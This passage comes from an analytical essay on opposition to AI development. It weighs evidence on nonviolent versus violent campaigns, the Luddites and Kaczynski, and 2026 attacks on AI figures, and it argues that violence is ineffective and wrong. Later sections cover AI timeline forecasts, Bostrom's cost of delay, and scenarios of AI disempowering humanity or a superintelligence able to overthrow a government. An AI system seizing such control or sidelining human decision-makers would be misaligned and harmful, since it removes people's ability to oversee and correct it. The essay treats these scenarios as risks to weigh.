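One weakness of his sample is that a list drawn up in the 2000s leaves out groups that won long before, such as the movement that drove France out of Algeria in 1962. Many groups on the list also had enormous aims, such as replacing a government, but so does anyone who hopes to end AI development worldwide.

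In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared violent and nonviolent campaigns to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or gain independence. Among the 323 campaigns they studied between 1900 and 2006, 53 percent of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. They attribute the difference mainly to the number of participants. Far more people will join a strike or a march than a guerrilla force, including parents, older people, and relatives of the soldiers who have to decide whether to shoot.

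Nonviolent campaigns have since become less successful. In a 2020 article Chenoweth reported that fewer than 34 percent of those since 2010 had succeeded, compared with about 65 percent in the 1990s. Average peak participation had also fallen, from 2.7 percent of the population to 1.3 percent. This may be partly because governments have learned to divide movements and organizers rely too much on protests they can call quickly online. But only 8 percent of violent campaigns since 2010 had succeeded. So although most nonviolent campaigns now fail, they succeed about four times as often as violent ones, up from about twice as often in the past.

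This comparison cannot prove that nonviolence caused the difference, because people may take up arms mainly where the government is so brutal that any campaign would probably fail. Critics also point out that many campaigns in the nonviolent group included some rioting. Stop AI has little basis for expecting victory once 3.5 percent of Americans join, since campaigners against AI in a democracy want a law rather than a revolution. Even revolutions can fail after passing that threshold, as Bahrain's 2011 uprising did.

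Omar Wasow's 2020 study of American protests in the 1960s is closer to the AI case because the protesters wanted new policies from an elected government. Wasow found that the Democratic vote rose by about 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points in counties near peaceful civil rights protests. He estimated that violent protests in 1968 moved white voters toward the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points, probably enough to decide that year's presidential election.

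### Can extremists help moderates?

A few extremists might still increase support for the moderates in their movement, for example by making them look reasonable. Sociologists call this the *radical flank effect*, a term that also covers cases where extremists reduce that support.

In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group, whose methods and aims were the same in every version, and about another group, which in some versions used radical methods such as destroying property. The radical methods increased support for the moderate group, but radical aims did not. However, in six experiments published in 2020, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff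 found that blocking highways or vandalizing property reduced support for the movement that did it. Both results can be true if people turn against the radicals and prefer the moderates by comparison.

A study of an actual protest found a small effect in the same direction. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the motorway around London in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. By analogy, Stop AI might win PauseAI some support when it blocks a door.

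We can learn little about shooting or firebombing from these studies, because Just Stop Oil's protesters did not attack anyone and the people in the experiment read a few paragraphs instead of weeks of news about a murder. In a 2015 study of 106 nonviolent campaigns, Chenoweth and Kurt Schock found that real armed groups had no consistent effect on whether the campaigns succeeded, but fewer people tended to take part when an armed group was fighting for the same cause. Losing participants would be serious for a movement whose London march drew about 1,000 people.

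### The Luddites and other machine breakers

The Luddites were skilled textile workers, and most objected to particular uses of machines. In Nottinghamshire, where the attacks began in March 1811, stocking knitters smashed the frames of employers who cut wages or used untrained workers to make shoddy goods. Cloth finishers in Yorkshire and weavers in Lancashire soon joined. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers. That April, two Luddites died in a failed attack on a Yorkshire mill, and others murdered a mill owner, William Horsfall. In January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York.

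The historian Eric Hobsbawm called machine breaking "collective bargaining by riot", since workers had no legal unions. Some Nottinghamshire employers did raise wages for a while, but the violence did not save the cloth finishers' trade. According to figures quoted by the historian E. P. Thompson, the number of Yorkshire mills using one of the hated machines rose from 5 to 72 between 1806 and 1817. By then more than a third of the county's 3,378 finishers had no work.

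Farm laborers who destroyed threshing machines in southern England in 1830 did better. Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that the machines did not return on the old scale for years. The courts hanged 19 people and transported about 500 to Australia. Farmers lost little by giving up the machines, because labor was cheap and unemployed laborers cost them money in poor relief. AI companies and governments would lose far more by giving up advanced AI.

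Violence may also have helped to stop a nuclear plant at Lemóniz in northern Spain. Between 1978 and 1982, the Basque separatist group ETA killed five people who worked on the plant, and it never opened. But the plant had also faced large peaceful protests, and in 1984 the government halted other plants that ETA had not attacked. Even if the killings were decisive, they stopped construction at only one site. AI companies can move their work elsewhere, and their rivals would carry on.

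### Did Kaczynski have to kill to be heard?

Kaczynski defended his murders as a way of getting published. In paragraph 96 of his manifesto, he wrote that a publisher would probably have rejected it if he had simply submitted it, and that even in print it would have attracted few readers because entertainment is more fun. He wrote that "we've had to kill people" to make a lasting impression.

Kaczynski was right that the bombs brought him attention, since no newspaper would otherwise have printed so long a text by an unknown author. But few people read the whole text and no revolution followed, according to the sociologist Musa al-Gharbi in *One Lesson To Learn From Ted Kaczynski*. Publication led instead to his arrest. There is also no sign that the bombs slowed technology. Personal computers and the internet spread during the years he was mailing bombs.

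The National reports that Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, considers Kaczynski more popular now than at the time of his crimes. Many young people share his sayings online without knowing much about what he did. Bill Joy took Kaczynski's argument seriously when he read it in Kurzweil's book, before he knew who had written it, which suggests that the argument could persuade people by itself. Kaczynski could answer that Kurzweil would never have quoted him if he had remained unknown.

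But others, including Ellul, had found readers for similar ideas without hurting anyone. Kaczynski's biographer Alston Chase, whom al-Gharbi quotes, says that readers ignored the manifesto because its ideas were already so familiar. Kaczynski's excuse is also doubtful because he first killed someone in 1985, ten years before he demanded that newspapers print the manifesto, and because he had written in his journal that he wanted revenge.

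Al-Gharbi adds that the murders were pointless by Kaczynski's own reasoning, because he believed the system would destroy itself anyway. This criticism is not quite fair, since the manifesto also argues that an earlier collapse would do less harm. But Kaczynski never showed that killing a computer store owner brought a collapse closer.

### The attacks of 2026

Shortly before 1 a.m. on April 6, 2026, someone fired 13 shots at the home of Indianapolis city councillor Ron Gibson while he and his eight-year-old son were asleep. Neither was injured. Semafor's *Data-center proponents targeted by shooter* (2026) reports that the attacker left a note reading "No Data Centers". Gibson had supported a $500 million data center in his district, which a city commission had approved five days earlier over residents' objections. Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?*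 (2026) said in late October that police had still not arrested anyone.

On April 10 somebody threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set an outside gate on fire but injured nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where prosecutors say he threatened to burn down the building and kill the people in it. They also say he was carrying a document that warned of humanity's "impending extinction" and threatened AI executives.

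California prosecutors charged him with attempting to murder Altman and a security guard, and with attempted arson. Federal prosecutors added charges of possessing an unregistered firearm and damaging property with explosives. WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports a possible sentence of 19 years to life on the state charges. His public defender, Diamond Ward, entered not-guilty pleas to the state charges on May 5. She had told reporters in April that the case was "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026).

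Ward says her client was suffering from acute psychosis. At a hearing on July 8, the court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for a program that replaces prosecution with treatment. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that the defense was not requesting the program at the time and that the judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19. In late October, Exame still reported only his not-guilty pleas. If Ward is right, his case is weaker evidence of what fear of AI leads people without mental illness to do.

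Riley McCabe (2026) examined both attacks in *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute. According to Exame, the institute counts them as terrorism, which it defines as violence by people outside government who intend to kill and to advance a political aim by intimidating a wider audience. It thinks opposition to AI could become a new motive for terrorism in the United States, but it found no link between the attacks and no organization behind them. Neither attack killed anyone.

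Lubrano has found a similar pattern in a larger set of incidents in Europe and North America. Lone individuals and small cells carried out most of the attacks. Some coordinated with one another, but he thinks it would be misleading to call the attacks an international campaign. The attackers include anarchists, extreme environmentalists and fascists, as well as people with no clear ideology. Nobody has compiled a full database, partly because researchers have filed many of these attacks under "left-wing" or "environmentalist". Lubrano believes such violence is increasing, but without a consistent count it is hard to say by how much.

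Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, of the Royal Military College of Canada, has proposed that AI in particular might provoke violence because it causes grievances about work, state power and personal life, while an "accountability gap" makes it hard to say who is responsible for a particular harm (described in Abrams, 2026, *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*). For example, a woman whose insurer's software rejects her claim may find no employee who made that decision, and may then blame whoever is most visible. This explanation is plausible, but it fits Moreno-Gama's case poorly, since the writings that prosecutors attribute to him are about human extinction, not about anything AI had already done to him.

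### Do warnings about extinction encourage violence?

Yudkowsky has repeatedly rejected violence by individuals. His practical reason is that an attack on one company would leave the others free to continue, so only governments acting together could stop AI. Stop AI rejects violence too. In November 2025 it announced that one of its founders had assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence, and that it had expelled him and alerted the police.

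After the attack on Altman's home, the Future of Life Institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, said that "violence and intimidation of any kind have no place" in the debate about AI. PauseAI said that Moreno-Gama had no role in the group but had joined its online forum about two years earlier. Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026) reports that he posted about 34 messages there. None explicitly called for violence, though someone had flagged one as "ambiguous".

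Some critics think these groups' language encourages violence even when the groups condemn it. The philosopher Émile Torres warned in 2023 that people who took Yudkowsky's forecasts literally might attack AI researchers. Others blame the industry. Veilleux-Lepage told an audience in Washington that executives inflame grievances with "AI evangelism", his term for presenting AI as inevitable and certain to change everything. Abrams cites Altman's warning to a Senate committee that the technology could "go quite wrong". Altman suggested that a critical profile in *The New Yorker* may have contributed to the attack, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House Enters Not Guilty* (2026). He also called the fear of AI justified.

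A true warning can still lead somebody to violence. If campaigners kept quiet, voters would lose information they need, and companies would face less pressure to be careful. But campaigners can say how uncertain their forecasts are, avoid describing AI researchers as murderers, and offer frightened listeners something lawful to do. These steps will not always be enough. Moreno-Gama had publicly supported peaceful measures against AI, according to his lawyer. Nobody knows how many other people campaign groups have kept from violence.

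### Lawful opponents and extremists

Researchers who study anti-technology violence also warn governments against treating everyone who opposes AI as a potential terrorist. Lubrano (2026), in *A Silent Escalation*, says that fears about jobs, the environment, loss of control and extinction deserve serious consideration, and that people harmed by new technology should have a voice in shaping it. He adds that repressing or ignoring them could produce more extremists. Even Anti-Tech Resistance, which wants to dismantle the whole technological system, pursues that aim lawfully.

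Abrams reports that American police have begun monitoring local opponents of data centers as a possible threat to national security. She wants the authorities to focus on signs of violent intent and politicians to respond to the public's concerns. She cites as an example 14 states that were considering pausing data center construction while they studied its effects. Veilleux-Lepage similarly complains that executives treat regulation as a concession to extremists.

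Fear of rewarding the attackers is a poor reason to reject good restrictions on AI. Most people who want such restrictions have never threatened anyone, and a legislature that rejected a good law because a violent person also wanted it would let that person decide its policy.

Abrams has also written about research that seems to support closer monitoring. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) cites a study that found "a robust association between technological fear and support for political violence" among American adults. The association does not show that fear causes the support, and very few people who tell a survey that violence can be justified ever commit it.

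Fear of AI is also much too common to identify dangerous people. About 170 million American adults, or 64 percent, think AI is developing too fast. If even 1,000 of them were planning violence, the police would have to investigate about 170,000 people with this opinion for each one who was dangerous. Far fewer people make threats, so investigating threats would give the police a better chance of preventing an attack and leave lawful campaigners alone.

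## What is to be saved, and how much time there is

Suppose Kaczynski, Heidegger and someone who works on AI safety today agreed on every fact about AI, including how likely a disaster is, whether a treaty would hold and what an attack would achieve. They would still disagree about what to do, because they want to save different things.

Kaczynski wants to save freedom in his own sense of the word, and he would accept mass death to do so. At the start of his manifesto, he concedes that industry has greatly lengthened life in rich countries (1) and that the system may eventually achieve "a low level of physical and psychological suffering" (2). He thinks the reduced suffering would not justify permanently turning people into "mere cogs in the social machine".

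In his 1955 speech, Heidegger imagined a third world war that annihilated humanity, and said that a "far greater danger" threatens once the risk of such a war is gone. He feared that calculation might become the only way people think. He wanted to save "man's essential nature", which he saw as the capacity to ask what things mean.

Most people who worry about AI care first about survival. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, with no mention of freedom or meaning.

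### A safe and prosperous world run by machines

Imagine that AI systems grow the food, cure most diseases, settle disputes fairly and keep the peace. Nobody is poor or has to work. People can spend their days as they like, but they no longer decide anything important, and they could not take over from the machines even if they wanted to.

Kaczynski would reject this world even if everyone in it was comfortable. He says history shows that leisured aristocracies become bored and demoralized, unlike those that have to fight for their power (34). He names no examples, and there are obvious exceptions, such as Charles Darwin, who never needed a salary and spent some fifty years on natural history. Kaczynski would call Darwin's work a surrogate activity, so evidence that people in the machine-run world were busy and happy would not change his mind. He would also object if the machines set aside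 a wilderness for people to hunt and farm in, because they would live there only with the machines' permission.

Heidegger would want to know whether people in this world still asked what their lives meant. They would have plenty of time to ask, so he would not have to condemn the arrangement outright. But he did not expect comfort to make people thoughtful. In 1955 he complained that Germans who had kept their homes were often more homeless than those driven out, because they were "chained to radio and television". Machines that could run the world could presumably also make television far more absorbing.

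People worried about AI would disagree about this outcome. Someone who cares only about survival would be relieved. Jonas would not be, since he wanted humanity to go on as beings who can be responsible for something, and people living this way would be responsible for very little. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, reports that many people share his opposition to "handoverism", the view that humanity should hand the future over to AI. He admits that once a superintelligence exists, strong forces will push toward a handover and every known alternative will look worse in some way. One alternative is to let a few people command the machines, which would be rule by Kaczynski's tiny elite. In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz suggests that if people cannot avoid a handover without doing something worse, perhaps they should not build such AI.

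This disagreement is easy to miss when people talk about "loss of control". An OpenAI employee who writes as roon, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*, complains that some people use the phrase as a euphemism for extinction, while others mean something closer to gradual disempowerment. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether they would choose the machine-run world for certain over a human-run world with a 10 percent chance of extinction. Anyone who hesitates agrees with Kaczynski that people can survive and still lose something very important, though they need not agree that preventing that loss is worth billions of deaths.

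### Heidegger's ranking

An obvious objection to Heidegger is that a war that killed everyone would also end meditative thinking, so by his own standard it would be at least as bad as a peace in which nobody thinks meditatively. It would probably be worse, because a thoughtless society might recover. Heidegger says in the speech that thoughtless people keep their capacity to think and only let it "lie fallow", like a field. They could use that capacity again, but extinction would destroy it. Heidegger also calls on his listeners to find a way through the atomic age "and out of it", which only survivors can do.

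The best reply is that Heidegger was comparing how well people can defend themselves against the two dangers. In 1955 everyone knew hydrogen bombs were dangerous, and many people were working to prevent a war. Hardly anyone campaigns against thoughtlessness, and the people it affects may not notice it. He says the greater danger threatens "precisely when" the danger of war has been removed, which is when people would feel safe. Similarly, a doctor might call high blood pressure a greater danger to her patients than gunshots, because it causes no pain and they ignore it. She would not mean that it is worse than being shot. On this reading Heidegger's remark is sensible, but it gives nobody a reason to prefer a war or to try less hard to prevent extinction.

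A defender could also say that the loss might be permanent. Heidegger warns that people might throw away their nature, not just neglect it. If machines altered people so that they could no longer wonder about anything, nobody could recover that ability, and by Heidegger's standard this would be about as bad as extinction. Most people would still disagree, because they value much else in a human life, such as the pleasure a child takes in swimming in a river without ever asking what the river means.

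### Forecasts in late 2026

Forecasters disagree about how long people have to settle such questions. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, shortened its forecasts sharply on November 10. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that unless somebody deliberately slows development, AI will probably reach the point in 2027 where a company would do better with AIs doing all its research than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

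Their main evidence is METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, from which they calculate that AI itself accounts for a speedup of 1.7 times. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November. They then used several methods to project when AI will surpass human researchers. Their own model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate, gives February 2027. A simpler projection of AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing promising research, gives July or September 2027. A projection based on workers' own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. Several of these methods rely on the same information about Anthropic, so a mistake in it would shift their results together.

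The group's forecasts have also changed a lot in a year. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (Isshiki, 2026) reports that the group's December 2025 model predicted superintelligence in about July 2034. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Updating on new evidence is sensible, but forecasts that have changed this much could change again, in either direction.

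Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast popular with AI researchers, also changed his mind. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. His main argument is that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from making addition errors to solving famous open problems within three years. One difference is that a computer can check a proof cheaply, while testing an idea about AI may take weeks on expensive chips.

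Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, is even more worried about the next twelve months. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano gives a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, companies could within a year have a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. Mowshowitz himself thinks AI will more likely than not fall short of replacing the best researchers in 2027, though only by a little.

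Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. In a discussion with Kokotajlo that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI research will set off an explosive feedback loop within three years. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent.

They disagree mostly about whether AI can keep improving itself faster than the remaining problems get harder. Suppose the first doubling of AI's research ability takes 12 months. If each later doubling takes 30 percent less time than the one before, ten doublings take a little over three years. If each takes 10 percent longer, ten doublings take about 16 years. A modest difference in the trend can therefore move the date by more than a decade, and nobody can yet measure the trend precisely.

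Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the short forecasts rely too much on tidy benchmarks. He compares the forecasts with OpenAI's and Google's data on work inside the companies, where tasks are messier. Between June and October, the length of tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80 percent reliability grew much more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario predicted. Naam uses little if any data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures, while METR relied on Anthropic's private ones. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* notes that this leaves outsiders guessing how much of METR's report to believe. Naam and METR could both be right if Anthropic is further along than OpenAI in automating its research.

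### What a yearly risk does to waiting

Heidegger said that a thinker's work might take three hundred years to have an effect. Whether it is safe to wait that long depends on how likely an irreversible change is in the meantime. If the chance of such a change is *h* each year, the chance of going *n* years without one is (1 − *h*)ⁿ.

| Chance each year | Not yet after 3 years | After 10 years | After 30 years | After 300 years |
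|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 99% | 97% | 74% |
| 1% | 97% | 90% | 74% | 5% |
| 5% | 86% | 60% | 21% | 1 in 5 million |
| 20% | 51% | 11% | 0.1% | practically none |

A constant 5 percent chance each year gives a median of about 2040, Erdil's date for full automation. A constant 20 percent chance gives roughly even odds within three years, close to Kokotajlo's view of the feedback loop. Neither man thinks the chance is the same every year, and automation need not be irreversible. But if it did lead to an irreversible change, even Erdil's slower timetable would leave almost no chance of waiting three hundred years.

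Heidegger could answer that the turning will be sudden, so it might come next week, but he gave no reason to expect it soon.

Slow cultural change does better than three centuries of waiting, but not by much. About 42 percent of American adults smoked in 1965, the year after the government's report on smoking and cancer, and about 12 percent did in 2022. If attitudes toward AI changed that slowly and the yearly risk was 5 percent, the chance of the change coming in time would also be about 5 percent. Borgmann's cooks and musicians would improve their own lives much sooner, but they could not rely on their example to protect everyone else.

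If inspections and treaties held the yearly risk at 0.1 percent, as in the first row of the table, the chance of getting through three hundred years would be about three in four. Someone who believes that only a deep change in human understanding can save us therefore has a strong reason to support the officials and campaigners who might keep people alive until that change comes.

### How short deadlines tempt people to rash acts

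Someone convinced that everything will be decided next year has little reason to protect their savings, reputation or clean record, which are mostly useful later. If the deadline passes and nothing has happened, they will need all three. Companies face a similar temptation to skip safety tests when a rival may be only weeks behind.

Predictions of imminent disaster have helped to justify terrible policies before. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the American biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that "hundreds of millions of people will starve to death" in the 1970s. Many officials and foreign donors shared his alarm about population growth, especially in India. During the 1975–77 state of emergency, the Indian government sterilized millions of people, many of them by force or under threat of losing pay, housing or food rations. The government had other motives too, but fear of disaster made the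 coercion look responsible. Famine on the scale Ehrlich predicted never came, partly because farmers planted better varieties of wheat and rice.

Even a person who cares only about results should hesitate before committing everything to one year. Suppose a campaign for an AI law can either spend all its money in 2027 or build support steadily. Spending everything raises the chance of a law in time by 6 percentage points if 2027 is the decisive year, but by nothing if the decisive year is later. Building steadily adds 2 points in the first case and 10 in the second. If *q* is the probability that 2027 is decisive, spending everything is better only if 6*q* is greater than 2*q* + 10(1 − *q*), which requires *q* to be above 71 percent. The AI Futures Project's range for the chance that AI outdoes top experts before 2028 has an upper end of 65 percent, which is below that threshold. But if steady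 work added only 4 points when the decisive year is later, the threshold would drop to 50 percent.

Given this uncertainty, Mowshowitz sensibly advises that a plan should not assume the crucial events will come after 2027, but should still work if they do. Urgency is therefore a good reason to take reversible steps sooner, such as a temporary pause, but not to take irreversible ones. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. But he and Kokotajlo agreed that the chance of explosive progress is already high enough to need a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonizing China if it may want a treaty.

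### The cost of delay to people now alive

A pause can also lead to more deaths, as accelerationists argue, because a superintelligence might cure many diseases of old age. Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread concern about misalignment, examines this problem in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive will eventually die without it. For the sake of the argument, he considers only the interests of people who already exist.

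In his simplest calculation, people have about 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence ended aging, so that everyone had the low death rate of a healthy young adult in a rich country, they could expect about 1,400 years. Building it immediately would then lengthen the average life if (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *p* is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any *p* below about 97 percent.

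That calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it, but people could also build it later. Bostrom therefore considers how quickly safety research might reduce the danger. Under many of his assumptions, the best course is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before fully using it.

How long it is worth waiting depends partly on how fast safety research reduces the risk. As a rough example, suppose the risk of disaster is 20 percent today and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting one year lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. About 0.75 percent of people would die during that year, and each would lose an 80 percent chance of a very long life, a loss equivalent to about 0.6 points of risk. Waiting remains worthwhile for about ten years, until the risk has fallen to 7 percent and the yearly reduction no longer exceeds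 the loss from deaths. If research removed only a hundredth of the remaining risk each year, the first year would lower the risk by just 0.2 points, and waiting would not be worthwhile.

The most important objection to the 2026 paper is that it leaves out future generations. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom himself argued that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years to a utilitarian who counts everyone who might ever live. The two papers are consistent because they concern what is best for different groups of people. A reader who cares somewhat about future people will want to wait longer than the 2026 paper suggests.

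The result also depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, people with 40 years left would benefit on average only if the risk was below 33 percent. The old and the young would then disagree about when to go ahead. An 80-year-old with eight years left would gain at any risk below about 71 percent, but a child with 70 years left would gain only if it was below 22 percent. And if weaker AI can find many of the same cures, humanity has a safer option to try first.

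Bostrom's comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A patient can refuse a risky operation, but a company that builds a superintelligence takes the risk for everyone, including the child and people who would rather live out their 40 years.
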